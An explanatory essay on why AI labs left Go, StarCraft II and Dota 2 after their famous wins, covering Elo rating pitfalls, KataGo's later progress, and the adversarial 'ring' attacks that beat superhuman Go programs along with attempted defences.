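# Why AI labs stopped working on Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 after their famous wins, and what that did to the record of AI progress

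## What does it mean for a lab to leave a game, and how is playing strength measured?

Between 2015 and 2019, two AI labs, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, built programs that beat leading professionals at the board game Go and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016 and the world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017. OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, the team OG, in April 2019. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II's online ladder. Both labs then turned to other work, leaving hobbyists, academics and other companies to find out how much better a program could get.

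Game results matter even to people who never play, because they are among the few long series that show AI passing from beginner to beyond the best human. Writers cite them in disputes about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index on a research wiki about the future of AI, lists five series on how long AI took to cross the human range, four of them for games: chess, Go, English draughts and StarCraft.

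### The three games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Both see the whole board. A game lasts about 150 moves, with around 250 legal choices at a typical turn. In AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, each side had two hours of thinking time plus a little overtime.

StarCraft II is played in real time, without turns. Each player picks one of three races, starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, raises an army and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Players can see enemy units only when their own units can, so good players scout and guess the rest. A game takes about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step.

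In Dota 2, two teams of five start in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a particular structure in the other's base. A team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. Games last about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI Five made some 20,000 decisions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Valve, the publisher, keeps releasing versions that change the rules, the map and the heroes, and the makers of StarCraft II do much the same. A result in either game therefore applies to one version of it, a complication that Go does not have.

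### Self-play and the human range

All three projects relied on self-play, which means training a program on games against itself or earlier versions of itself. The plainest example is AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop. A neural network takes in a board position and returns a probability p for each move, along with a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. At the start its settings are random and both outputs are worthless. A search procedure then uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations for each move, and usually ends up preferring better moves than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides of a whole game in this way. For every position it stores the search's move probabilities, π, and the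 eventual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large network weights

The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games for training the network. A new network replaced the current best one in generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 trial games against it. The first training run produced 4.9 million games in three days, and a second, with a larger network, produced 29 million in forty days.

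A program trained by self-play can cycle through strategies without improving. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where a program that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. To avoid this, OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. DeepMind went further with AlphaStar and trained a "league" of agents, including some whose only purpose was to find flaws in the main ones. AlphaStar also started by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, so self-play accounts for only part of its skill.

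The human range is the span of skill from a beginner to the best human player. In Go it runs from 30 kyu, the beginner's grade, through the amateur dan grades to 9 dan professional. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs had passed the bottom of that range by 1987 and reached the top in 2017, so the crossing took more than thirty years. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) estimates a crossing of about 21 years, from 1998 to 2018, and puts a question mark for the end of the superhuman period. Both crossings would be shorter if the range included only people who had trained seriously for years, because it would be far narrower.

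### Elo ratings

To say how wide the human range is, or how far above it a program stands, one needs a scale. The usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. A player's expected score against an opponent depends only on d, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the expected score to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The rating gap implied by a result is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the average score per game divided by one minus that score.

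AlphaGo Zero won 89 games and lost 11 against AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The odds are 89/11, or 8.09. The base-10 logarithm of that is 0.908, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of about 363 points. A hundred games is a small sample, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 250 to 470. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, Silver and colleagues rated the two programs 5,185 and 4,858, a gap of 327, which is fairly close to the match result.

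In the other, more extreme case, OpenAI (2019) reported that the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a 99.9% win rate against the one that had lost eight months earlier at The International, the game's annual championship. Odds of 999 to 1 have a logarithm just under 3, so the gap is about 1,200 points. This figure is less reliable, because one more loss in a thousand games would lower the win rate to 99.8% and the gap to about 1,080. OpenAI also ran the comparison on the newest version of Dota 2, on which the older program had never trained, and acknowledged in a footnote that this favoured the newer program. The formula gives no finite gap for a perfect score, such as AlphaGo Zero's 100 to 0 win over the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

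Because only rating differences matter, gaps add up along a chain of opponents. Grace uses this to place AlphaGo Zero above Ke Jie, whom it never played. If the AlphaGo version that played Ke Jie would have won more than 11% of its games against him, then a program that beats that version 89% of the time should beat him more than half the time. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that one number captures a player's strength against every opponent, which isn't true when there are cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games. Elo has to give all three the same rating, so it wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing. Among the agents in AlphaStar's league, Vinyals and colleagues found about three million cycles of this kind that involved at least one flaw-finding agent, but only about 200 among the main agents alone.

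*Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, divides the range of human chess skill into steps of 200 rating points. An adult beginner is rated about 600, and the world champion is eleven steps higher, at about 2,800. The best chess programs are another four steps above the champion.

### Why ratings from separate pools do not compare

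Subtracting a professional's rating from AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 does not, in general, show how much stronger AlphaGo Zero was. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone in a group changes no prediction within it. Games within a group therefore determine only the differences between its members' ratings, and comparing those ratings with another group's requires games between the two groups.

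Even human chess ratings can't be compared directly across systems. Ratings on the website Chess.com run more than 200 points above those of FIDE, the international federation, for players of the same strength. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) describes six separate rating systems that US Chess keeps for its own events, with different ones for fast and slow games and for play online and over the board. The Buffalo notes also mention Elo ratings for American football teams, most of which fall between 1,300 and 1,700, but these can't be meaningfully ranked against a chess master's 2,372.

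Programs that train by self-play make the problem worse because they mostly play versions of themselves. Silver and colleagues therefore included AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui in their calculation, writing that the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". So any comparison between AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 and a human player's rests largely on a handful of games played by older, weaker versions. AlphaStar has ratings in two pools. In its training league, the DeepMind team gave one of the game's built-in computer opponents a rating of zero and measured the others from there. Its public rating came from games against people on Battle.net, the official online service.

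That public rating is an MMR, or matchmaking rating, the Elo-like number that online games use to pair players of similar strength. Under the model that StarCraft II's publisher, Blizzard, supplied to DeepMind, a lead of 400 MMR predicts a win about 76% of the time, the same as a lead of 200 Elo points. MMRs from different games can't be compared directly. A rating of 3,500 in StarCraft II puts a player in the top 22%, whereas OpenAI equates 5,000 in Dota 2 with about the 95th percentile. OpenAI used another scale, TrueSkill, for its own tests during training. A lead of 8.3 TrueSkill points means an 80% win rate, as does a lead of about 240 Elo points.

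### Three senses of leaving

"Leaving a game" can mean that a lab retires its program from public matches, stops developing it, or keeps it closed so that nobody else can test it. Accounts of these projects tend to treat the three as one event, but they happened at different times.

Retirement is easier to put a date on than the other ways a lab can leave a game. In May 2017, Hassabis and Silver announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the Wuzhen summit, where AlphaGo had just played Ke Jie, was the program's final match event. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five "as a competitor" two days after the win over OG. DeepMind's October 2019 announcement about AlphaStar contains no retirement notice, and the closest thing to an end date is the publication of the *Nature* paper.

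Work on a game could continue after a lab retired its program. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, by far its strongest Go program up to then, five months after AlphaGo's last match. OpenAI wrote in its retirement notice, "This isn't the end of our Dota work", and in May and June 2019 it trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, a gap of more than 675 Elo points, and was still improving when they stopped training it. "Exit" is best kept for the moment when a lab stops trying to get better at a game. A lab can still use the game to test general methods after its exit, as DeepMind did with Go.

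Keeping a program closed has the longest-lasting effects. DeepMind hoped that other developers would build strong Go programs from its papers, and published enough for them to try. But while AlphaGo Zero stays inside DeepMind, outsiders cannot play it against newer programs, and without those games the Elo gap is unknown. Outsiders can still study what the labs released, which differed from case to case.

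| Date | Event | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2017 | DeepMind retires AlphaGo from match play | 50 games of AlphaGo against itself, and the promise of a teaching tool |
| 18 October 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero | The method in detail, and game records |
| 15 April 2019 | OpenAI retires OpenAI Five as a competitor | Four days of open public play, 18–21 April |
| 30 October 2019 | AlphaStar's paper appears in *Nature* | Replays of its online games, and pseudocode for the training method |

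## How did DeepMind leave Go, and how much stronger did Go programs become afterwards?

AlphaGo played Ke Jie three times at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017, and won every game. In between, it partnered professionals in a pairs match and played against a team of five 9-dan players. Hassabis and Silver announced AlphaGo's retirement as the summit ended.

They gave two reasons. The week had been "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program", and the team wanted to develop general algorithms that might one day help scientists find cures for diseases, cut energy use or invent new materials. Neither reason concerned how much stronger a Go program could become. Morris (2017) wrote in *Google's AlphaGo A.I. Retires After Dominating Humanity's Best Players* that AlphaGo had "little left to prove", which was fair if the aim was to beat people.

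Besides the 50 self-play games and the teaching tool, DeepMind promised a final academic paper. It released the tool in December 2017 as a website with AlphaGo's estimates for common openings. The paper, on AlphaGo Zero, showed that DeepMind's own methods could produce a much stronger program than the one it had retired.

### How strong AlphaGo had become

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master in a tournament that also included two older versions of AlphaGo. GPUs are graphics chips, which most AI developers use for training, and TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

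| Version | Best-known result | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat professionals 60–0 online and Ke Jie 3–0, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The biggest jump, more than 1,100 points, came between the Lee Sedol and Ke Jie matches. Much of it probably came from changes to the neural network's design. When Silver and colleagues swapped AlphaGo Lee's type of network for a residual network, whose layers add corrections to a signal instead of replacing it, AlphaGo gained over 600 points. Merging the separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions added about 600 more.

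AlphaGo Zero may still have been improving when DeepMind ended its training after forty days, and Silver and colleagues give no reason for stopping then. It drew level with Master after 21 days (DeepMind, 2017) and finished 327 Elo points above it, an average gain of about 17 points a day over the last 19 days. This figure is approximate because DeepMind tracked progress during training with much faster games than it used in the tournament that produced the final ratings. The average could also hide a plateau in the final week.

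AlphaGo Zero was still improving well into the second half of its training run, though far more slowly than in its first days. A change in settings can't explain these late gains either. Programs often jump in strength when developers lower the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of examples shifts the network, but DeepMind had already lowered it for the last time after about 600,000 of the 3.1 million training steps.

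### Go as a test of general methods

DeepMind left competitive Go in May 2017, but its programs kept playing the game. That December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a "fully generic" version of the AlphaGo Zero method that could learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go from the rules alone. In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, a lead of about 70 Elo points. DeepMind reported no match against the much stronger version trained for forty days, which suggests that it was not trying to set a record in Go.

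In 2019 DeepMind described MuZero, a more general program than AlphaZero. AlphaZero had used the rules to work out what each possible move would lead to, whereas MuZero learned its own model of the game and searched with that. Go was now just one of the games DeepMind used for testing, along with chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games.

DeepMind never released the trained networks or the working code of AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. Anyone who wanted a Go program of that strength had to build it from the papers and pay for the training again.

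### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero

Training a Go program with AlphaZero's method took a lot of computing power. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) puts DeepMind's main AlphaZero run in Go at 5,000 TPUs for several days, the equivalent of one TPU running for about 41 years. Facebook's copy of the method, ELF OpenGo, took 2,000 GPUs about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Leela Zero, led by the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, spread its training across volunteers' computers over several years. Bugs slowed the first 10–15% of that training, and the project later used some of ELF's games, but its final networks were much stronger than ELF's.

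David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, built the Go program KataGo. He kept DeepMind's self-play loop and looked for places where it wasted computation.

One source of waste in training is that each game gives the program only one result to learn from, while every position in it gives an example of which moves the search preferred. The program therefore needs many quick games to learn to judge positions, but slower, more careful play to learn to choose moves. KataGo mixed the two by searching 600 positions on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest at the start of training. This averaged 225 a move, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600. KataGo learned only from the turns with a full search. Wu later raised the two limits to 1,000 and 200.

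Exploration was another. Programs of this type add random noise to their move choices so that they sometimes try something unexpected, but a good move may look bad at first glance and never get a second look. KataGo guarantees each move it tries a minimum number of looks:

minimum looks = √(2 × P × N)

Here P is the probability the network gives the move after noise is added, and N is the total number of looks in the search. When N is 600, a move with a 1% probability gets at least three or four looks. Most such moves are bad, so before training, KataGo subtracts the extra looks that the search would not have chosen on its own. Otherwise, the network would learn to recommend moves just because the search had been forced to examine them.

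Wu also changed the network. The standard design processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so it is slow to connect events in opposite corners. KataGo adds layers that compute averages and maximums over the whole board and feed them back into the local calculations. This matters because of "ko", a kind of repeated capture in which a threat anywhere on the board can decide a local fight.

KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's next reply, the final score, and which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction identifies where the mistake was, which the result alone doesn't show.

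Finally, Wu gave the network some facts about Go, including which stones an opponent can capture in a "ladder", a forced chase that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero, which had to learn them without being given such facts, did so only late in its training.

Wu tested each change by training a version without it for about two days and measuring how much longer that version needed to reach the same strength.

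| Change | Training speed-up |
|---|---|
| Mixing full and quick searches | 1.37× |
| Forced looks, subtracted before training | 1.25× |
| Whole-board layers | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and minor shortcuts | 1.55× |

Multiplied together, these come to about 9. The first four, which would work in many other games, account for a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on Go account for a factor of 2.6.

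The 50-fold reduction in computation reported in Wu's paper comes from a comparison with ELF. KataGo passed ELF's final model after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about 1.4 GPU-years against ELF's 74. Wu suspects that his short tests understate the benefits of several changes, which were still growing when he stopped, and he attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. He estimates a reduction of about tenfold compared with Leela Zero. KataGo was only slightly stronger than ELF at this point, winning between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches, a lead of 69 to 96 Elo points. By 2019, Wu had mainly shown that one person with a modest cluster could reach a level for which a large company had recently needed thousands of chips.

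### KataGo's gains up to 2026

According to the KataGo project's history of its early runs, the final network of that 19-day run scored 908 on the project's own scale. The next major run, from December 2019 to June 2020, ended at 1,919. Between networks of the same size, the gain was about 740 points.

That run also shows how easily one can mistake a temporary plateau for the limit of a method. Its best network was rated 1,687 after 117 days and 1,690 after 145. Wu spent those four weeks trying outside data, with mixed results. He then cut the learning rate twice, and the rating rose by 229 points in under two weeks.

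In November 2020 the project began its first run open to the public. By late 2026, according to KataGo's training site, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million training games, compared with 29 million in AlphaGo Zero's long run. Ratings in this run use yet another scale. A post in the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* reports a rating of 13,227 for a network from the first tenth of the run, and notes that the figure had dropped noticeably as more test games came in. In a 2026 forum post, Eelco de Groot reports a provisional 14,156 for a much later network. The gain is about 930 points, with wide error margins on the second figure.

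KataGo has kept getting stronger since. In August 2026, it began switching to transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Its developers say the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. In September, they said training problems were probably still limiting the new networks.

These ratings cover only the networks, and better search software adds to them. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, Wu, posting as lightvector, credits one update with about 75 Elo points for the same network. KataGo's *Releases* describes a later change that reorganised the search as a graph, with gains ranging from zero to nearly 100 points.

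These ratings probably overstate the improvement. According to the training site, they may be "mildly inflated" because the networks play only each other. A bigger distortion comes from letting both players examine the same number of positions, even though larger networks take longer on each one. The site estimates that doubling a network's speed is worth 150 to 250 points. If the newer network in the comparison above were four times slower, giving both networks the same amount of time would cut its 930-point lead by 300 to 500 points, leaving a lead of 430 to 630.

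Adding up small rating leads can also overstate the total difference in strength. KataGo's developers caution that a network rated 400 points above another might win slightly fewer than the ten games per loss that the ratings imply.

### Measuring KataGo against people

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a study of attacks on Go programs, estimates KataGo's strength on a scale that includes human players. Its estimates imply a rating of about 5,120 for one KataGo network examining 4,096 positions per move. The highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. Under the Elo formula, a player with that rating would beat the network in about one of every 1,300 games played without a handicap.

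Playing 1,300 games to check is impractical, but a handicap can bring the expected result close enough to even for a few games to be informative. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading player, met KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, gives the conditions. Shin started each game with two stones on the board, worth about 17 points. He had five hours, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and the organisers stopped it from calculating while Shin was thinking. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says these terms were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances.

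Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5. KataGo therefore reduced Shin's 17-point head start by about 12 points in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, so someone who read only the headline would conclude that humans had caught up.

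The match suggests that KataGo, at 20 seconds a move, is about two stones stronger than the best human, though three games are too few for a much more precise estimate. A longer thinking time might well increase the gap. Playing from behind is also a separate skill, because the program has to induce mistakes that it would not make itself. KataGo's developers trained it for handicap games, but claim only that it plays them "reasonably".

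### Is any successor stronger than AlphaGo Zero?

Later Go programs are almost certainly stronger than AlphaGo Zero, but nobody can prove it because AlphaGo Zero has never played any of them. The evidence is indirect, and some of it is much weaker than it looks.

DeepMind published many of AlphaGo Zero's games, but using KataGo to count the points each move lost would bias a comparison of the two programs in KataGo's favor. Every move on which they disagree would count against AlphaGo Zero, including any where AlphaGo Zero's choice was better.

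Results against people don't help much with the comparison either. AlphaGo Master went 60–0 and 3–0 in even games, whereas Shin received a handicap, and a perfect score puts no upper limit on a program's lead. AlphaGo Zero has no public record against professionals.

Older programs are also too weak to serve as shared opponents. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone, a commercial program in its tournament, at around 1,900. Given the gap between their ratings, the Elo formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero would lose to Crazy Stone about once in 160 million games, so beating Crazy Stone every time would not show whether another program was stronger or weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

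AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 and KataGo's of 5,120 are on different scales, and comparing them gives opposite results with and without search. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055, while the 2024 study implies about 2,740 for KataGo's, which would put AlphaGo Zero about 300 points ahead. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 using five seconds a move, enough to examine perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 positions. KataGo examined only 4,096, and each doubling had added about 200 points to its rating, so it might be 200 to 400 points ahead if both programs examined the same number of positions.

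The best evidence comes from Leela Zero, which can stand in for AlphaGo Zero because it followed AlphaGo Zero's published method and its last networks had the same 40 blocks of layers. KataGo's developers guess that one of those last networks would rate between 1,250 and 1,450 on their 2020 scale. KataGo finished that year at 1,919 with a network of the same depth, roughly 470 to 670 points higher, and it has improved since.

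AlphaGo Zero would have to have been around 500 points stronger than Leela Zero to match the KataGo of 2020. This is possible, since Leela Zero had early bugs and relied on a mix of volunteer hardware, and the developers call their own placement of it very rough. But KataGo has since trained on several times as many games as AlphaGo Zero, using a more efficient method, and has improved by hundreds more points. Today's networks are very likely to be clearly stronger than AlphaGo Zero, though nobody knows by how much.

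### How far from perfect play?

A program can be far better than every human and still not play perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) defines perfect play as choosing an optimal move from every legal position, as judged by an exact solver. No such solver exists for Go on the full board. Researchers have completely solved the game only on very small boards, such as 5 by 5.

A program that loses more than half its games to any opponent, with the players alternating colours, still can't be perfect. White usually gets 7.5 points for moving second, so there are no draws, and the same colour always wins under perfect play. A perfect player would win every game with that colour, and so at least half its games overall. AlphaGo Master won only 11% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, so it wasn't perfect. AlphaGo Zero's 11 losses don't show that it was imperfect, since a perfect player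 could lose with the other colour. KataGo's best network of 2020 was imperfect, because later ones beat it.

The benefit of extra thinking time also suggests that KataGo can still improve a lot, at least when its searches are short, since a perfect player would gain nothing from more time. In KataGo's public run, doubling the speed adds 150 to 250 Elo points, so the faster of two otherwise identical players should win 70 to 80% of the time. The project's test games use only some hundreds of positions per move, and the benefit probably shrinks in longer searches.

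In some special positions, a program's moves can be checked exactly against perfect play. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) built a set of endgame puzzles that break up into separate parts, so a solver can calculate the exact score and every optimal move. They used the puzzles to test how KataGo's ability to play perfectly depends on its training and on the amount of search.

KataGo's own developers have found errors as well. KataGo Books, a collection of deeply analysed openings for small boards, describes a position on a 7-by-7 board, less than a seventh the area of a full one, that KataGo misjudges in ordinary play. Only a much longer analysis revealed the mistake. The project's *Extra Networks* page lists positions on the 9-by-9 board that its main networks also got significantly wrong. Jane Street describes a separate training run for a famous composed problem, Igo Hatsuyoron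 120, in which KataGo began its practice games from positions within the problem. Together with the attacks that beat KataGo with otherwise poor play, these cases show that even the strongest Go program makes serious mistakes. Nobody can say how many Elo points or handicap stones separate it from perfect play, because the result of perfect play on a full board is unknown.

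## Did the Go programs have weaknesses that the famous matches missed?

In 2022, researchers found a mistake in KataGo's play that even an amateur could trigger in nearly every game. DeepMind had retired AlphaGo five years earlier, and many professionals had been studying with KataGo without noticing the problem.

### Average and worst-case strength

Matches and ratings measure a program's average strength, which is how well it does against opponents who are trying to play good Go. Its worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best at beating it, even if that opponent plays badly against everyone else. Go has about 10^172 positions, so nobody can identify that opponent for certain. Researchers can only train an opponent to look for weaknesses. If it finds one, the program's worst case is at least that bad, but a failed search doesn't rule out weaknesses that a better search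 might find.

In AlphaGo's famous matches, Lee Sedol had five games and Ke Jie three, which left them little room to search for weaknesses by trying odd strategies. Other players had no copy of AlphaGo to experiment on.

Still, self-play gave some reason to expect few weaknesses. A program training this way always faces an opponent that could punish its mistakes, and some idealised forms of self-play provably lead to play that no opponent can exploit.

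### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested that expectation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They chose KataGo because it was the strongest public Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacking program, the "adversary", could give KataGo's neural network any position and get its output, but could not access the network's internal settings. Anyone who downloads an open program has at least this much access. KataGo did not change during the attack, so it could not learn from its losses.

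The adversary began with random settings and a much smaller network than KataGo's. It trained in a variant of the self-play loop, always against KataGo, and learned only from its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained player would lose almost every game to a strong KataGo, so Wang and colleagues started with early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. After the adversary reached the newest network, they increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 positions per move.

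The first exploit was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. People then agree on which stray stones are as good as captured and remove them, but the rules for computer play leave them on the board. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary then passed too and won when the points were counted. KataGo had trained with these rules, so this was a real error, but it mostly disappeared once KataGo searched ahead. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

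Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the patched program, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. It also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary examined only 600 positions per move. The team estimates that KataGo is already superhuman when it examines more than 128, and that examining 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

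Training the adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days, 14% of the estimated minimum used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of that minimum, already won 94% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's own summary, they considered cancelling the run and let it continue only because they had idle GPUs. The win rate rose sharply a few days later.

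The adversary beat KataGo in 97.3% of their games, but it plays like a novice. It ranked around 17 kyu over more than 2,300 public games on the online server KGS, and a member of the team who was new to Go beat it. Its win rate against KataGo, taken alone, would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo. Elo ratings cannot capture a cycle like this, in which KataGo beats professionals, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

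### How the attack works on the board

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker first places a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and cuts off its escape before KataGo defends it. The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

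KataGo badly underestimates the danger to such rings. For most of the game it usually puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A human player would see the threat much earlier. The adversary wins this way only on boards of at least 12 by 12, since it fails to set up the ring on smaller ones.

More search helps KataGo avoid losing moves, but not always. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had examined 1,600 possibilities and chosen a losing move. When it examined 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of them. They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while examining a million possibilities per move. It didn't find the right move in any of those, even after examining a billion.

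### Human wins and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would make a professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes the method as surrounding the program's stones while distracting it elsewhere.

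Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other players have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF.

These low figures reflect the adversary's limits more than the other programs' resistance to the attack. An experienced Go player, commenting on the team's summary, explained that Go programs misjudge the same final positions but choose different moves on the way there. The adversary had memorised KataGo's habits and often left openings that KataGo would not use, so another program could happen to play into one and escape without detecting the threat. People using the attack tend to close those openings, so their version probably works better against other programs.

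### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo, playing without search, was winning 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

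*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by four of the eleven researchers and one new colleague, tested three defences. The first was the training on ring positions that KataGo's developers had since expanded. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program built around a transformer. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs had all used convolutional networks, and the weakness might have arisen because these process a board in small neighbourhoods.

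In the table, the old attack is the original adversary, which beat the undefended KataGo 97% of the time at 4,096 positions per move. The new attacks came from further training against each defended program. Numbers in brackets show how many positions the defender examined per move.

| Defended program | Old attack's win rate | New attacks' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096) |
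| KataGo, December 2023 | Almost none | 65% (4,096); 91% with a different exploit (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Almost none | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few per cent at most | 42% (65,536); 81% by a separate attacker (512) |
| Transformer program | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of its games when the defender examined 4,096 positions, and across the nine rounds, attacking took 18 times as much computing power as defending. But *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's account for general readers, says the defences did not protect the program against attackers it had not played before.

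One of KataGo's developers, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, gave a plausible reason. Fights around a ring vary enormously with the ring's size, the state of the stones inside it and how much room each group has left. Rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo gets too little practice to learn every variety, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well. A new attacker needs to find only one variety that KataGo still gets wrong.

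The exploit in the second row has a different cause. KataGo gives away two stones because it predicts that it can capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo's developer found that its predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the repetition rule applied. The rule almost never affects the result, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. More search fixes this mistake fairly easily, because the trap is only two or three moves deep.

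Adding transformer layers to the network may help with the rings. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70% with a purely convolutional network to 24% with the mixed one. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, and the other defences failed when they were tested that way.

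*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* names self-play as a likely cause of the vulnerability, since convolutional networks had apparently been ruled out. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on human games, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Rings are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples explains both results better than self-play does.

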